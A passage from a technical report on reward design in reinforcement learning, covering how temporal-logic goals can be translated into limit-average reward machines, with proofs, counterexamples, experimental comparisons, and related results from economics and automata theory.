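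1. A policy can meet the goal with certainty by visiting the station once and then staying on the road forever. Every policy that maximises the probability of the goal must behave like this.
2. The steps before the car settles on the road do not affect the limit average, which therefore equals the reward r for staying on the road.
3. Some policy is optimal for the limit average. By assumption it meets the goal, so the highest achievable limit average is r.
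4. "Always stay" also has a limit average of r, so it is optimal too, but it never visits the station. This contradicts the assumption.

Knowing the environment exactly would not help the designer, because the proof concerns a single, fully specified environment. But the proof relies on policies with memory. A stationary policy drives to the station with the same probability p whenever the car is on the road. If p is 0, the car never visits the station, and if p is positive, it visits infinitely often with probability 1. Every stationary policy therefore fails the goal, so a reward of 0 everywhere correctly ranks them all as equal.

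The same paper shows that a reward function without memory can fail for a goal such as "always eventually the bell rings" if the designer does not know the transition probabilities, even though the goal, like a limit average, ignores the beginning of a run. In a version of its example, an agent can gamble or wait. The gamble leads with probability u to a room where the bell rings at every step, and otherwise to a room that is silent forever. If the agent waits, the bell rings with probability v, and the agent then chooses again.

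If u is 1 and v is 0, only the gamble meets the goal, so a step in the ringing room must earn more than a silent step of waiting. If u is then lowered slightly and v raised slightly, the two averages barely change, so the gamble still has the higher limit average. But the gamble can now fail, while an agent that always waits will hear the bell infinitely often with probability 1. For example, with a reward of 1 per ring, u = 0.9 and v = 0.01, gambling averages 0.9 and waiting about 0.01.

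### What a translation must guarantee

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) requires an optimality-preserving translation to work without knowledge of the transition probabilities. The translation may use only the states, the actions, the starting state, the goal and labels that record which conditions hold in each state. The objective it produces must preserve optimality whatever the probabilities are. This is stricter than Subramani and colleagues' test of expressive power, which lets the designer choose rewards to suit the probabilities.

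Discounted rewards fail this test even for the goal "eventually reach the target", and even with unlimited memory. Suppose a shortcut reaches the target immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good. A slow route has a 0.001 chance of reaching the target at each step, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the shortcut scores 0.9 and the slow route about 0.09. A higher γ would correct the ranking for these probabilities, but Alur and colleagues prove that for any choice of rewards and γ, some probabilities make the wrong policy optimal.

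A limit average can exactly express the goal of reaching a target. A reward machine gives a reward of 0 until the agent first reaches the target and 1 at every step from then on. A run that reaches the target averages 1 and any other run averages 0, so a policy's limit average equals its probability of reaching the target. Swapping the two rewards, and replacing the target with the unsafe states, gives a machine for "never enter an unsafe state". With both machines, every policy's limit average equals its probability of satisfying the goal, even if the policy has memory, so both machines are order-preserving as well as optimality-preserving.

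The petrol-station goal has an equally simple machine. It records whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one, and gives a reward of 1 per step while the record shows one visit. The record never moves backwards, so it eventually stops changing. The run's long-run average reward is therefore 1 if the car makes exactly one visit and 0 otherwise.

"The bell rings infinitely often" is harder to translate, because no finite part of a run determines whether it is true. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine whose only input is the labels gives an optimality-preserving translation of such a goal for every environment. They left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could translate this goal and the rest of LTL.

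Alur and colleagues' framework also covers changes to the environment. A sampling-based reduction may add states and actions, as long as a program that can only sample from the original environment can simulate the new one. One such reduction pairs each environment state with a reward machine's memory state. A reduction is robust if near-optimal policies for the new task correspond to near-optimal policies for the old one. Alur and colleagues show that no robust reduction to discounted rewards exists for goals of reaching a target or staying safe.

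### Paying the agent to commit to a loop

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* solves the open problem by constructing a suitable machine. The construction is easier to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities.

The designer first converts the goal into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite automaton whose acceptance rule consists of pairs of state sets (A, R). It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits A infinitely often and R only finitely often. Every ω-regular goal has such an automaton. The designer then forms the product of the environment and the automaton, in which each state pairs an environment state with an automaton state.

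An end component of the product is a set of states with at least one permitted action in each. The permitted actions never lead out of the set, and they let the agent get from any state in it to any other. The component is accepting if, for some pair (A, R), it contains a state from A and none from R. With probability 1, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component, and the run meets the goal exactly when that component is accepting.

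Paying the agent 1 for every step in an accepting end component can reward a policy that never meets the goal. The paper shows this with a small counterexample, retold here with a patrol robot. At its dock, the robot can wait or drive to a gate, and from the gate it always returns to the dock. The goal is to visit the gate infinitely often. The dock and the gate, with all their actions, form an accepting end component, so a robot that always waits at the dock would earn 1 per step without ever visiting the gate.

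The accepting component contains a smaller, non-accepting component in which the agent waits at the dock. Rewarding the agent only at the gate would avoid this problem but would favor frequent visits. As in the bell example, the agent may then prefer a risky route with frequent rings to a sure one with rare rings.

The solution is to use components that permit exactly one action in each state, which the paper calls accepting simple end components. An agent that follows these actions keeps visiting every state in the component. Every accepting end component contains a simple one. The procedure for finding it starts at a state with several permitted actions and keeps one that begins a route to an accepting state without returning to the first state. It then deletes another of that state's actions, drops any states that are no longer reachable, and repeats until each state has one action. In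 the patrol example, deleting "wait" leaves the loop from the dock to the gate and back.

The designer lists enough simple components to cover every state that belongs to one. Each covered state is assigned the action from the first component on the list that contains it. The reward machine follows the automaton's state and has one additional memory state, "off". It works as follows:

- **In a covered state:** the machine pays 1. If the agent takes any action other than the assigned one, the machine switches off.
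- **In any other state:** the machine pays 0.
- **Once off:** the machine pays 0 forever.

Every run now averages either 1 or 0. A run averages 1 only if it eventually follows the assigned actions forever, and such a run meets the goal with probability 1. A policy's limit average therefore never exceeds its probability of meeting the goal.

The converse holds only after a change of policy. Any policy can be modified so that the agent follows the assigned actions as soon as it reaches a covered state. With probability 1, every run of the original policy that meets the goal reaches a covered state, and from there the modified policy has a limit average of 1. The modified policy's limit average is therefore at least the original's probability of meeting the goal.

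Together, the two inequalities imply that the highest limit average equals the highest probability of meeting the goal. A policy with the highest limit average must also have the highest probability, because its probability is at least as high as its average. By the same reasoning, a policy whose limit average is within 0.01 of the highest meets the goal with a probability within 0.01 of the highest.

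### When the designer does not know which transitions are possible

A designer usually cannot list the end components in advance, because an unobserved transition may still be possible. The general machine therefore records every product transition the agent has made. At each step, it computes the simple components as if the recorded transitions were the only possible ones. It gives a reward of 1 if the current state belongs to one of them and the machine is on.

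If the agent makes a familiar transition with an action other than the assigned one, the machine switches off. Unlike the simpler machine, it switches on again whenever the agent makes a new transition, because that transition may change which components exist. In the petrol-station example, the first "stay" after the visit earns 0 because the machine has not yet recorded it, and each later "stay" earns 1. If the car drives to the station a second time, it can never return to the component with exactly one visit, so it earns nothing from then on.

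The environment is finite, so the agent eventually stops encountering new transitions and the record stops changing. If the agent then earns 1 forever, it is following the assigned actions in a recorded component. That component could be wrong if one of these actions had an outcome the agent had not seen. But the agent takes each action infinitely often, so with probability 1 it eventually sees every possible outcome, and the component is real and accepting.

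This gives the paper's Theorem 12, that there is an optimality-preserving translation from ω-regular goals to limit-average reward machines. The theorem holds for every finite environment, with optimality judged over all policies, including those with memory. The answer to the open question about LTL is therefore yes.

Theorem 12 is consistent with the impossibility result for machines that read only labels. Such a machine has a fixed amount of memory, and the same machine must work in environments of every size. The machine in Theorem 12 reads states and actions, and its memory grows with the environment.

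That memory can be very large. The petrol-station example has two environment states, two actions and three automaton states, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 conceivable product transitions and 2^24, or about 17 million, possible records of them. Combining each record with three automaton states and an on/off switch gives about 100 million memory states, compared with four when the designer knows the possible transitions. A program does not need to list them all, because it can record transitions as they occur. But a learning algorithm that treats the machine's memory as part of the state may have to estimate values for many of these memory states.

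The paper also gives an algorithm that learns an optimal policy in the limit. However, Yang (2025) explains in *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* that in unrestricted environments, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a number of samples fixed in advance.

### A translation that lets the agent start again

The general machine usually produces a multichain product. In the petrol-station example, the agent can never return from "two visits" to "one visit", even though it can drive freely between the road and the station. Many learning algorithms for limit averages need a communicating environment, so their guarantees don't apply to such a product.

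An earlier translation, from *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022), avoids this problem for a narrower class of goals, called absolute liveness goals, in communicating environments. A run that meets an absolute liveness goal still meets it if we add any finite sequence of steps at the beginning. "Eventually P", "always eventually P" and "eventually always P" qualify. "Always P" does not, because adding one step where P is false would violate it.

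A designer can turn any achievable goal into an absolute liveness goal by putting "eventually" in front of it, but this may change what the goal means. "Visit the petrol station exactly once" becomes "at some point, exactly one visit remains". A car meets this new goal whenever it makes at least one visit but only finitely many, so a car that visits five times and never returns would succeed.

Even for absolute liveness goals, the product may not be communicating. For example, the Büchi automaton for "eventually always P, or eventually always not P" has a separate branch for each option, and an agent that has entered one branch cannot reach the other. Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the environment unchanged. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, a negative reward c for each reset and 0 for anything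 else. A run accepted after finitely many resets still satisfies the goal, because the goal does not depend on how the run begins.

The penalty must be large enough that resetting forever is never worthwhile. Suppose any deterministic stationary policy on the product resets on at least 1% of steps if it keeps resetting. With c = −100, the resets contribute at most −1 to such a policy's average reward, and the other steps contribute at most 0.99. Its limit average is therefore negative, while a policy that stops resetting has a limit average of at least 0.

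This translation rewards frequent accepting transitions, which was a mistake in the bell example. It is safe here because the environment is communicating, so the agent can always travel back and try again. If any policy can meet an absolute liveness goal with positive probability, some policy can therefore meet it with probability 1. The agent never has to accept a lower chance of meeting the goal in order to get more frequent rewards.

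The method's guarantee is weaker than that of Theorem 12, partly because the required penalty depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer may not know. The method therefore does not meet Alur and colleagues' strict definition of a translation, which requires one objective to work for all transition probabilities.

Second, the guarantee covers only deterministic policies that are stationary on the product. Suppose the goal is "eventually always P", and the agent can move freely between a P state and another state. It stays in the P state for one step, leaves, resets and returns, then repeats this with stays of two steps, three steps, and so on. The departures and resets become so rare that the limit average is 1, the same as for staying in the P state forever. But the agent leaves infinitely often, so it fails the goal.

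Kazemi and colleagues later extended the method to weakly communicating environments. The extension also requires that a run satisfying the goal still satisfy it after any finite beginning is removed, as is true of "always eventually P". "Eventually P" no longer qualifies, because the only P in the run might be in the part removed.

The two papers report the same experiments on ten small environments, whose products have between 29 and 15,426 states. They compare Differential Q-learning, an algorithm for limit averages, with two translations to discounted rewards, one by Hahn and colleagues from 2019 and one by Bozkurt and colleagues from 2020. In the first test, no method could reset the environment. Each method trained on each environment with 200 sampled combinations of settings, for 10 million steps per combination. The average-reward method always had some combinations that met the goal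 with probability 1, but in many environments no combination worked for the discounted methods.

In the second test, all three methods were tuned by hand. The discounted methods could reset the environment, but the average-reward method still ran without resets. Learning times in seconds for five of the ten environments were as follows.

| Environment | Product states | Average reward | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt and colleagues |
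|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| windyStoch | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Across the ten environments, the average-reward method was the fastest in three, the slowest in three, and in between or tied in the other four. It was the slowest in the two largest products. It was not consistently faster than the other methods when they had environment resets, so its main advantage in these experiments is that it can learn without resets. A penalty of −1 was enough in eight environments, but one needed −2 and another −150, which shows how hard it is to choose the penalty in advance.

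### Combining a logical goal with another reward

In their later paper, Kazemi and colleagues also consider a designer who has both a logical goal and an ordinary reward. For example, a robot might have to keep checking a gate but otherwise save energy. Among the policies with the highest probability of meeting the logical goal, the designer wants the one with the highest limit-average reward.

Sometimes only a policy with infinite memory is exactly optimal. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step by staying in one room, but its goal is to visit a second room infinitely often, and the round trip takes two steps that earn nothing. If it stays longer and longer between visits, it meets the goal and still has a limit average of 1. A finite-memory policy that meets the goal with probability 1 must visit the second room with positive frequency, so its average is below 1. A policy that earns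 k rewards between visits averages k/(k + 2), which is 0.9 for k = 18 and 0.99 for k = 198.

Kazemi and colleagues approximate such a policy by adding a switch to the reward machine. While the switch is off, the agent earns the ordinary reward, and at each step the switch turns on with a small probability β. While it is on, the machine lowers every reward below the lowest reward available with the switch off. The switch turns off again when the agent makes an accepting transition. The agent thus spends most of its time earning the ordinary reward, and occasionally has to make progress towards the logical goal. As before, the agent can return the automaton to its initial state by taking a penalty, and it can also take a penalty to turn the switch off.

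They prove that for any margin ε, the designer can choose a small enough β and then a large enough penalty that every optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary on the product has the highest possible probability of meeting the goal. Each such policy's ordinary limit average is also within ε of the best achievable by policies that maximize that probability. On the original environment, these policies have finite memory.

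A second theorem removes the margin by letting the probability β shrink towards 0 while the agent runs the learned policy. The published version allows β to shrink in any way, but the result can fail if β shrinks too fast. In the two-room example, if β is 1/(i + 1)² at step i, the switch turns on less than once on average over the whole run. With probability 1, the agent then eventually stops visiting the second room and fails the goal. If β is 1/(i + 1) instead, the probabilities add up to infinity, so the switch turns on infinitely often, but rarely enough that the limit average is still 1.

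The experiments tested the method with a fixed β on seven environments with 2 to 28 states. In all seven, the learned policies met the logical goal with probability 1 after less than two seconds of training. In the first environment, the two-room example, the average reward was 0.999 and the optimum is 1. In the other six, the optimum is 0 and the reported averages ranged from −0.100 to 0.004.

### From the best policy to the whole ordering

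The translation in Theorem 12 preserves optimality but not the ordering of policies. Suppose the patrol robot starts in a hall with two doors that lock behind it. One leads to the dock and the gate, and the other to an empty storeroom. The following table compares two stationary policies.

| Policy | Chance of choosing the dock | Behaviour at the dock | Probability of meeting the goal | Limit average under Theorem 12 |
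|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 0.9 | Drives to the gate half the time | 0.9 | 0 |
| Strict | 0.2 | Always drives to the gate | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The relaxed robot visits the gate infinitely often whenever it chooses the dock. But it also waits infinitely often, which is not the assigned action, so the machine eventually switches off permanently. The limit average therefore ranks the strict policy higher, although the relaxed policy is far more likely to meet the goal. An agent that explores by occasionally trying every action also scores 0.

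The translation by Kazemi and colleagues does not preserve the ordering either. Without the hall and the storeroom, a robot that always drives to the gate when it can spends half its time there and gets an average reward of 1/2. A robot that takes only half its chances to drive there gets 1/3. Both meet the goal with probability 1, so they should tie.

For stationary policies, a different machine preserves the whole ordering. This report derives the construction and the proof, which do not come from the cited papers. The machine tracks the state of a deterministic Rabin automaton and records every product transition so far. At each step, it computes the set of product states reachable from the current one through recorded transitions, including the current state itself. It gives a reward of 1 if, for some Rabin pair (A, R), this set contains a state from A and none from R, and 0 otherwise.

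The machine gives every stationary policy a limit average equal to its probability of meeting the goal:

1. Under a stationary policy, the environment and the automaton together form a finite Markov chain. With probability 1, the run enters a recurrent class K of this chain and makes each transition in K infinitely often.
2. After some finite time, the record therefore contains every transition in K.
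3. The record contains no transition from a state in K to a state outside it. The run had not visited any state in K before it entered the class, and it cannot leave afterwards.
4. From then on, the states reachable through the record are exactly those in K. The machine pays 1 at every step if K satisfies the automaton's acceptance rule and 0 at every step if it does not.
5. The run visits exactly the states in K infinitely often, so it meets the goal if and only if K satisfies the rule. Its average is therefore 1 if it meets the goal and 0 if it does not. Taking the expectation gives the result.

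In the hall example, this machine gives the relaxed policy 0.9 and the strict policy 0.2. The designer does not need to know the transition probabilities or even which transitions are possible. The proof also covers policies that use the automaton's state as well as the environment's.

Reward machines with limit averages can thus express every LTL ordering of stationary policies. They can also express every ordinary limit-average ordering, because a machine with one memory state is an ordinary reward function. Subramani and colleagues do not include reward machines with limit averages among their 17 formalisms, since they use reward machines with discounted rewards.

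An exact score also has the formula's weaknesses. A patrol robot that drives to the gate with probability one in a million per step scores 1, the same as a robot that always drives there, while one that never drives there scores 0. The score therefore doesn't reward an agent for visiting the gate more often.

The proof fails for history-dependent policies because an agent can leave misleading transitions in the record. Suppose the patrol robot starts at the dock, drives to the gate once, returns and then waits forever. The record still contains the trip to the gate and back, so the gate appears reachable from the dock and the machine gives a reward of 1 at every later step. The robot has a limit average of 1 but no chance of meeting the goal. The machine in Theorem 12 would switch off the second time the robot waited, but no finite machine can rank all history-dependent policies correctly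 when the goal is "infinitely often".

A learning algorithm can run into this problem even if it searches only for stationary policies. The agent usually treats the machine's memory as part of its state, so a stationary policy can read the record and follow the rule "drive to the gate if the record does not yet contain the trip, and otherwise wait". The order-preserving machine is therefore suitable for scoring policies without access to its record. If the agent has access to the record, the machine in Theorem 12 is the safer choice, because its optimal policies always maximise the probability of meeting the goal.

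## What economics and automata theory had proved, and what is undecided

Subramani and colleagues cite a 1996 study of algorithms for limit averages, then write that "we have not found any work on the expressivity of LAR", their abbreviation for limit-average rewards. The older work described below does not contradict them if expressivity means which orderings of policies an objective can produce. But economists and automata theorists had studied the same question for single infinite sequences. Economists had asked when someone who compares infinite streams of outcomes ranks them by their average, and automata theorists had asked which functions of an infinite sequence a finite machine can compute by averaging.

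### Ranking endless streams by their average

Economists use averages when they want to treat all generations, or all rounds of an endless game, alike. Marinacci (1998) observed in *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance* that the usual criterion was the lim inf of the running averages, and that nobody had derived it from conditions on preferences.

A patient decision-maker can ignore order when ranking finite streams, but requiring that no rearrangement change the rank of an infinite stream is too strong. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … contains infinitely many ones and zeros, so it can be rearranged to put the ones at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with zeros everywhere else. This lowers the average from 1/2 to 0. Marinacci proves that invariance under all rearrangements, together with standard conditions, leads to ranking streams by the lim inf of the single-step utilities,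 which is 0 for both arrangements.

He therefore allows only rearrangements that keep the frequency of each payoff level. The resulting criterion, the Polya index, is the lim inf of the average over the most recent small fraction of the stream. It equals the limit average whenever the limit average exists. For the doubling blocks of ones and zeros described earlier, the lim inf of the running averages is 1/3, but the Polya index is 0 because the most recent stretch is sometimes all zeros.

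Marinacci also studies the condition that payoffs in any finite number of periods do not matter. A slightly stronger condition leads to a criterion based on the worst average over all windows of a given length, as that length grows. This criterion can differ from the limit average even when the limit exists. For example, if every reward is 1 except for a block of k zeros starting at step 2ᵏ, for each k, the limit average is 1 but the worst-window score is 0.

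Li and Wakker (2024), in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, start from periodic streams, which repeat a finite block forever. If the outcomes are transitions, their utility function is a reward function. They prove that a person ranks periodic streams by average utility exactly when the preferences meet four conditions:

- **Ordering:** any two streams are comparable, and the ranking is transitive.
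- **Fairness:** reordering the outcomes within the repeated block does not change a stream's rank.
- **Independence:** if two blocks of equal length share an outcome in the same position, replacing it with another outcome in both does not change their ranking.
- **Archimedean condition:** if one block is better than another of the same length, enough repetitions of the better block outweigh any single setback.

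Some objectives from earlier sections fail these conditions. In the exclusive-or task, the designer ranks "A on the left, B on the right" above "A on the left, A on the right". Under independence, replacing the shared outcome "A on the left" with "B on the left" cannot reverse this ranking, so "B on the left, B on the right" would have to rank at least as high as "B on the left, A on the right", but the task ranks it lower.

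A designer who compares crash rates first, and speeds only when crash rates are equal, violates the Archimedean condition, because no number of fast trips makes up for one crash. Discounting violates fairness, and Li and Wakker use a discounted sum on periodic streams of numbers as an example that satisfies all their other conditions.

Unlike earlier characterisations, this one does not need to assume that utility is continuous. Suppose the outcomes are bad, medium and good, with utilities of 0 for bad and 1 for good. If a person is indifferent between "good, good, bad" repeated forever and medium forever, medium has a utility of 2/3. Longer blocks can have any fraction between 0 and 1 as their average utility, so a finite set of outcomes is enough to determine the utilities.

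Three more conditions extend the result to streams that are not periodic:

- No stream may have unboundedly good or bad running averages. In a finite environment this holds automatically.
- Each stream's running averages must settle. The doubling blocks fail this test because their running average keeps rising above 0.6 and falling below 0.4, and periodic streams with those two averages reveal the swings.
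- Whenever one stream is strictly better than another, two periodic streams must fit strictly between them in the long run. A designer who prefers a single reward of 1 followed by zeros to zeros throughout violates this condition.

The third condition therefore rules out using bias to break ties. Li and Wakker show with examples that no condition in the full list follows from the others.

In *A Characterization of Cesàro Average Utility*, Pivato (2020) had proved a similar theorem for outcomes that form a connected metric space, with a continuous utility function. Unlike an interval of incomes, a finite set of two or more transitions is not connected, so the theorem does not apply directly to a finite environment. According to Li and Wakker, the theorem concerns preferences over, roughly, the streams in which the frequencies of outcomes converge.

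Nakamura (2025), in *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams*, takes the utilities as given numbers and asks only how to combine them. His conditions include that swapping two generations does not matter and that adding the same amount to the same generation in both streams preserves their ranking. Together, these imply that moving utility from one generation to another does not matter either. For example, suppose two streams begin 3, 1 and 2, 2 and are otherwise identical. Adding 1 to the second generation in each gives 3, 2 and 2, 3, which tie by swapping, so the original streams tie too.

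Repeating this step allows the first T utilities to be replaced with their average. A consistency condition then extends the comparison to the whole stream. Suppose we replace everything after step T in each stream with the average of its first T utilities. If one stream is then at least as good as another for every sufficiently large T, the condition requires that it also be at least as good overall. With continuity and a weak efficiency condition, the only possible ranking is by limit average.

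The efficiency condition is weak because it applies only when every generation gains at least some fixed amount. Nakamura cites Diamond's 1965 result that no continuous ordering can both treat generations impartially and rank a stream higher whenever any single generation gains. Jonsson keeps the stronger efficiency requirement, which leads to bias optimality, while Nakamura keeps continuity and gets the limit average.

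The limit average does not rank streams whose running averages never settle. Nakamura shows that on all bounded streams, his conditions allow any continuous score that meets three requirements:

- It equals the limit average where that exists.
- It gives a strictly higher score to a stream that is better by at least some fixed amount at every late enough step.
- It never ranks a stream lower if its running total is at least as high from some step onwards.

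The lim inf and the lim sup of the running averages both satisfy the conditions, which therefore allow a score of either 1/3 or 2/3 for the doubling blocks.

A stronger condition requires that adding the same stream to two others preserves their ranking, which leaves only linear scores. These are special cases of Banach limits, which extend the ordinary limit to all bounded sequences and do not change when the sequence is shifted by a step. Linearity allows many scores but excludes the lim inf. The stream of doubling blocks and its copy with ones and zeros exchanged add up to 1 at every step, so their scores must add up to 1, but the lim inf gives 1/3 to each.

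| Characterisation | What a stream contains | Streams covered | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Wakker | Outcomes of any kind | Any collection that includes every periodic stream and meets the conditions | Streams with no finite limit average |
| Pivato | Points in a connected space | Roughly, streams whose outcome frequencies settle | Finite sets of two or more outcomes |
| Nakamura, first result | Numbers | Bounded streams with a limit average | Streams whose average keeps swinging |
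| Nakamura, extension | Numbers | All bounded streams | Unbounded streams; the ranking is no longer unique |

None of these theorems includes an environment, which would restrict the streams that can occur. In the two-state switch, each transition must start where the last one ended, so the agent can repeat the block 0→0, 0→1, 1→1, 1→0 but not the block 0→0, 1→1, 0→1, 1→0. The fairness condition compares both blocks. Li and Wakker's utilities are unique up to a change of scale and an added constant because the comparisons include such impossible streams. In an environment, by contrast, a designer can also add a potential difference to the rewards without changing any policy's limit average, because potential differences cancel on every loop the agent can follow and would affect the average only on impossible streams.

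The theorems also mostly leave out chance. A stream is normally a single certain sequence, whereas a policy produces a probability distribution over runs. Marinacci allows a lottery at each step of a stream, but he still requires preferences over all bounded streams of lotteries, including those that no policy can produce.

### Axioms for rewards in reinforcement learning

Some axioms were designed for reinforcement learning. Abel and Ho summarise a 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues about agents that see only a stream of observations and may use their whole history. For these agents, a reward function can represent preferences over policies if and only if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Under the fifth axiom, roughly, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by the discount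 γ, which may vary from step to step.

The theorem assumes that one policy is preferred to another if, from some horizon onwards, its outcomes are always preferred. If γ is 1 at every step, this is a form of overtaking rather than a limit average, because it compares total rewards over the first n steps for all large n. The policy with the higher limit average is preferred whenever the limit averages differ. But a reward of 1 followed by zeros is also preferred to zeros throughout, although both average 0. The assumption leaves some pairs unranked, such as Jonsson's two reward sequences whose totals overtake each other forever.

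Other discounts do not help. Recall the two-room environment in which the agent leaves the first room for good with probability α per step, and the limit average ranks "never leave" above all other policies, which tie. No rewards and discounts can produce this ordering under the eventual-preference assumption. The following proof is not from the cited papers:

1. For a fixed horizon n, the expected utility of a policy is a polynomial in α, however the designer values histories.
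2. If a policy with positive α ties with "leave immediately", their expected utilities are equal from some horizon onwards. That horizon may depend on α.
3. There are uncountably many values of α but only countably many horizons, so some horizon N works for infinitely many values of α.
4. For every n from N onwards, the polynomial therefore takes the same value at infinitely many points, so it is constant. "Never leave" then ties with "leave immediately" too.

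Under the test that Subramani and colleagues use, average reward and ordinary discounted reward can each express policy orderings that the other cannot. Abel and Ho list average reward among the goal languages with "greater expressivity" than discounted rewards, but by this test neither is strictly more expressive.

### What a finite machine can compute by averaging

*Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) studies finite automata that read infinite words and have a numerical weight on each transition. A limit-average automaton assigns a word the lim inf of the running average of its weights. A deterministic one is a limit-average reward machine that reads letters instead of the environment's transitions. A nondeterministic one can process a word in several ways, and the word's value is the supremum of the values these produce.

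With a threshold, such an automaton defines a set of accepted words, called a cut-point language. Suppose a one-state automaton gives 1 for each a and 0 for each b, and the threshold is 1. A word with b's at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is accepted, because its average is 1. A word with a b at every tenth step averages 0.9 and is rejected.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that this set is not ω-regular, so no temporal-logic formula can define it. Their proof uses the Borel hierarchy, which classifies infinite sets by complexity, but a direct argument also works. If a finite Büchi automaton accepted exactly these words, it would have to repeat states while reading a long stretch of a's. We could then cut the repeated parts from every stretch, keeping one visit to an accepting state if there was one. The automaton would still accept the resulting word, but the gaps between b's would have bounded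 length, so the word's share of a's would be below 1, which is a contradiction.

But if the threshold is isolated, meaning that no word has a value close to it, the cut-point language of a deterministic limit-average automaton is ω-regular. Within any part of the automaton where every state can reach every other, the possible averages fill the interval between the lowest and highest loop averages. An isolated threshold lies outside all these intervals, so acceptance depends only on the part where the run ends up. The paper leaves the nondeterministic case open.

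There are also ω-regular conditions that limit-average automata cannot express with any threshold, as Chatterjee and colleagues had shown in earlier work. "Infinitely many a's" is a natural candidate, and the following argument, derived here, covers deterministic machines. Let the other letter be b:

1. If the machine reads only b's from some point onwards, it eventually enters a loop. Each loop has an average reward.
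2. Feed it a word with single a's separated by longer and longer stretches of b's. Adjust the length of each stretch slightly so that every time the machine is in a given loop, the next a arrives at the same point of the loop.
3. The machine has finitely many loops, so it eventually visits them in a repeating order. If the stretches grow slowly, for example by about one step each time, the a's take up a vanishing share of the time, and the limit average is the mean of the averages of the repeating loops.
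4. This mean is no higher than the highest of those loop averages. A word that stops producing a's once the machine is in that loop has the highest average, although it contains only finitely many a's.

Therefore, no such machine can rank every word with infinitely many a's above every word with finitely many. Using the lowest loop average in step 4 also rules out the opposite ranking. The simplest example is a machine that gives reward 1 for each a and 0 otherwise. If the a's appear only at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the limit average is 0, the same as for a word with no a's.

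In an environment with one state and two actions, a policy with memory can produce any of these words, so no finite machine ranks all history-dependent policies correctly for such a goal, as claimed earlier. The order-preserving machine for stationary policies still works, because a stationary policy that keeps producing a's does so at a positive long-run rate.

Chatterjee and colleagues also ask, if a kind of automaton can compute two functions, which combinations of them it can also compute. The "complement" of a function is 1 minus its value.

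| Automaton | Maximum | Minimum | Complement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic limit average | No | No | No | No |
| Nondeterministic limit average | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deterministic discounted sum | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nondeterministic discounted sum | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The first row restricts designers less than it may seem to, because for deterministic machines the complement and the sum fail only when averages do not converge. On words where both averages converge, a designer can get the sum by running two machines side by side and adding their rewards, and the complement by replacing each reward r with 1 − r.

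A deterministic machine cannot always compute the minimum of two limit averages, even when every relevant average converges. One example is the smaller of the share of a's and the share of b's, which rewards an even balance. A machine that computed it would have to average 0 on a's forever and 0 on b's forever, from any memory state it can reach. If long blocks of a's and b's of equal length alternate, the machine spends almost all its time in loops that average 0, so its score is close to 0 when the correct value is 1/2.

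If only stationary policies matter, a designer can reward balance in this one-state environment with a machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the action changes. A policy that chooses a with probability p then has a limit average of 2p(1 − p), which rises as p approaches 1/2. The machine undervalues policies with memory that alternate between long blocks of each action, because the action rarely changes. The automata results concern all words, so a negative result about words may not hold for stationary policies.

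Limit-average automata with weights of 0 and 1 can express the same functions as those with rational weights between 0 and 1. Instead of assigning 1/3 to every step, a machine can assign 1 to every third step and 0 to the rest, using extra memory to carry the remainder. With discounting, this delay changes the total. Suppose γ = 0.9, each a earns 0.95 and each b earns 0. The word with one a followed by b's forever is worth 0.95, so a machine with weights of 0 and 1 must assign 0 to a first a. Its value for a's forever is then at most 9, but the correct value is 9.5.

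Second, changing every weight by at most ε changes a limit average by at most ε. The same change can shift a discounted sum by as much as ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. Even with a limit average, a small error can change which words meet a threshold if the threshold is not isolated.

Automata theory thus covers machines with memory but not policies or probabilities. It also compares exact values, whereas a policy ordering stays the same when any strictly increasing function is applied to the scores.

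### Settling the blanks for policies with memory

Besides their main comparison, Subramani and colleagues give a table for history-dependent policies, with some cells blank because they had no answer. Four of the blank cells concern whether a formalism based on discounted occupancies can express every limit-average ordering. A discounted occupancy is the expected number of times a transition occurs, with an occurrence at step t counted as γ to the power t. The four formalisms are:

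- outer multi-objective rewards
- generalised outer multi-objective rewards
- functions from occupancies to numbers
- direct orderings of occupancies

Policies with equal occupancies must tie under all four. Finding policies with equal occupancies and different limit averages is therefore enough to settle the four cells. In an example derived here, the environment has one state and two actions, a and b, and the reward is 1 for a and 0 for b.

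For γ = 1/2, a policy that tosses a fair coin between a and b at every step has the same occupancies as a policy that plays b once and then a forever. The total weight of all steps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so the coin policy has an occupancy of 1 for each action. The other policy has an occupancy of 1 for b, from the first step, and 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1 for a. However, the limit average for a is 1/2 under the coin policy and 1 under the other.

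For any other γ, replace the fair coin with one that selects a with probability γ. Both policies then have these occupancies:

- **Action a:** γ/(1 − γ)
- **Action b:** 1

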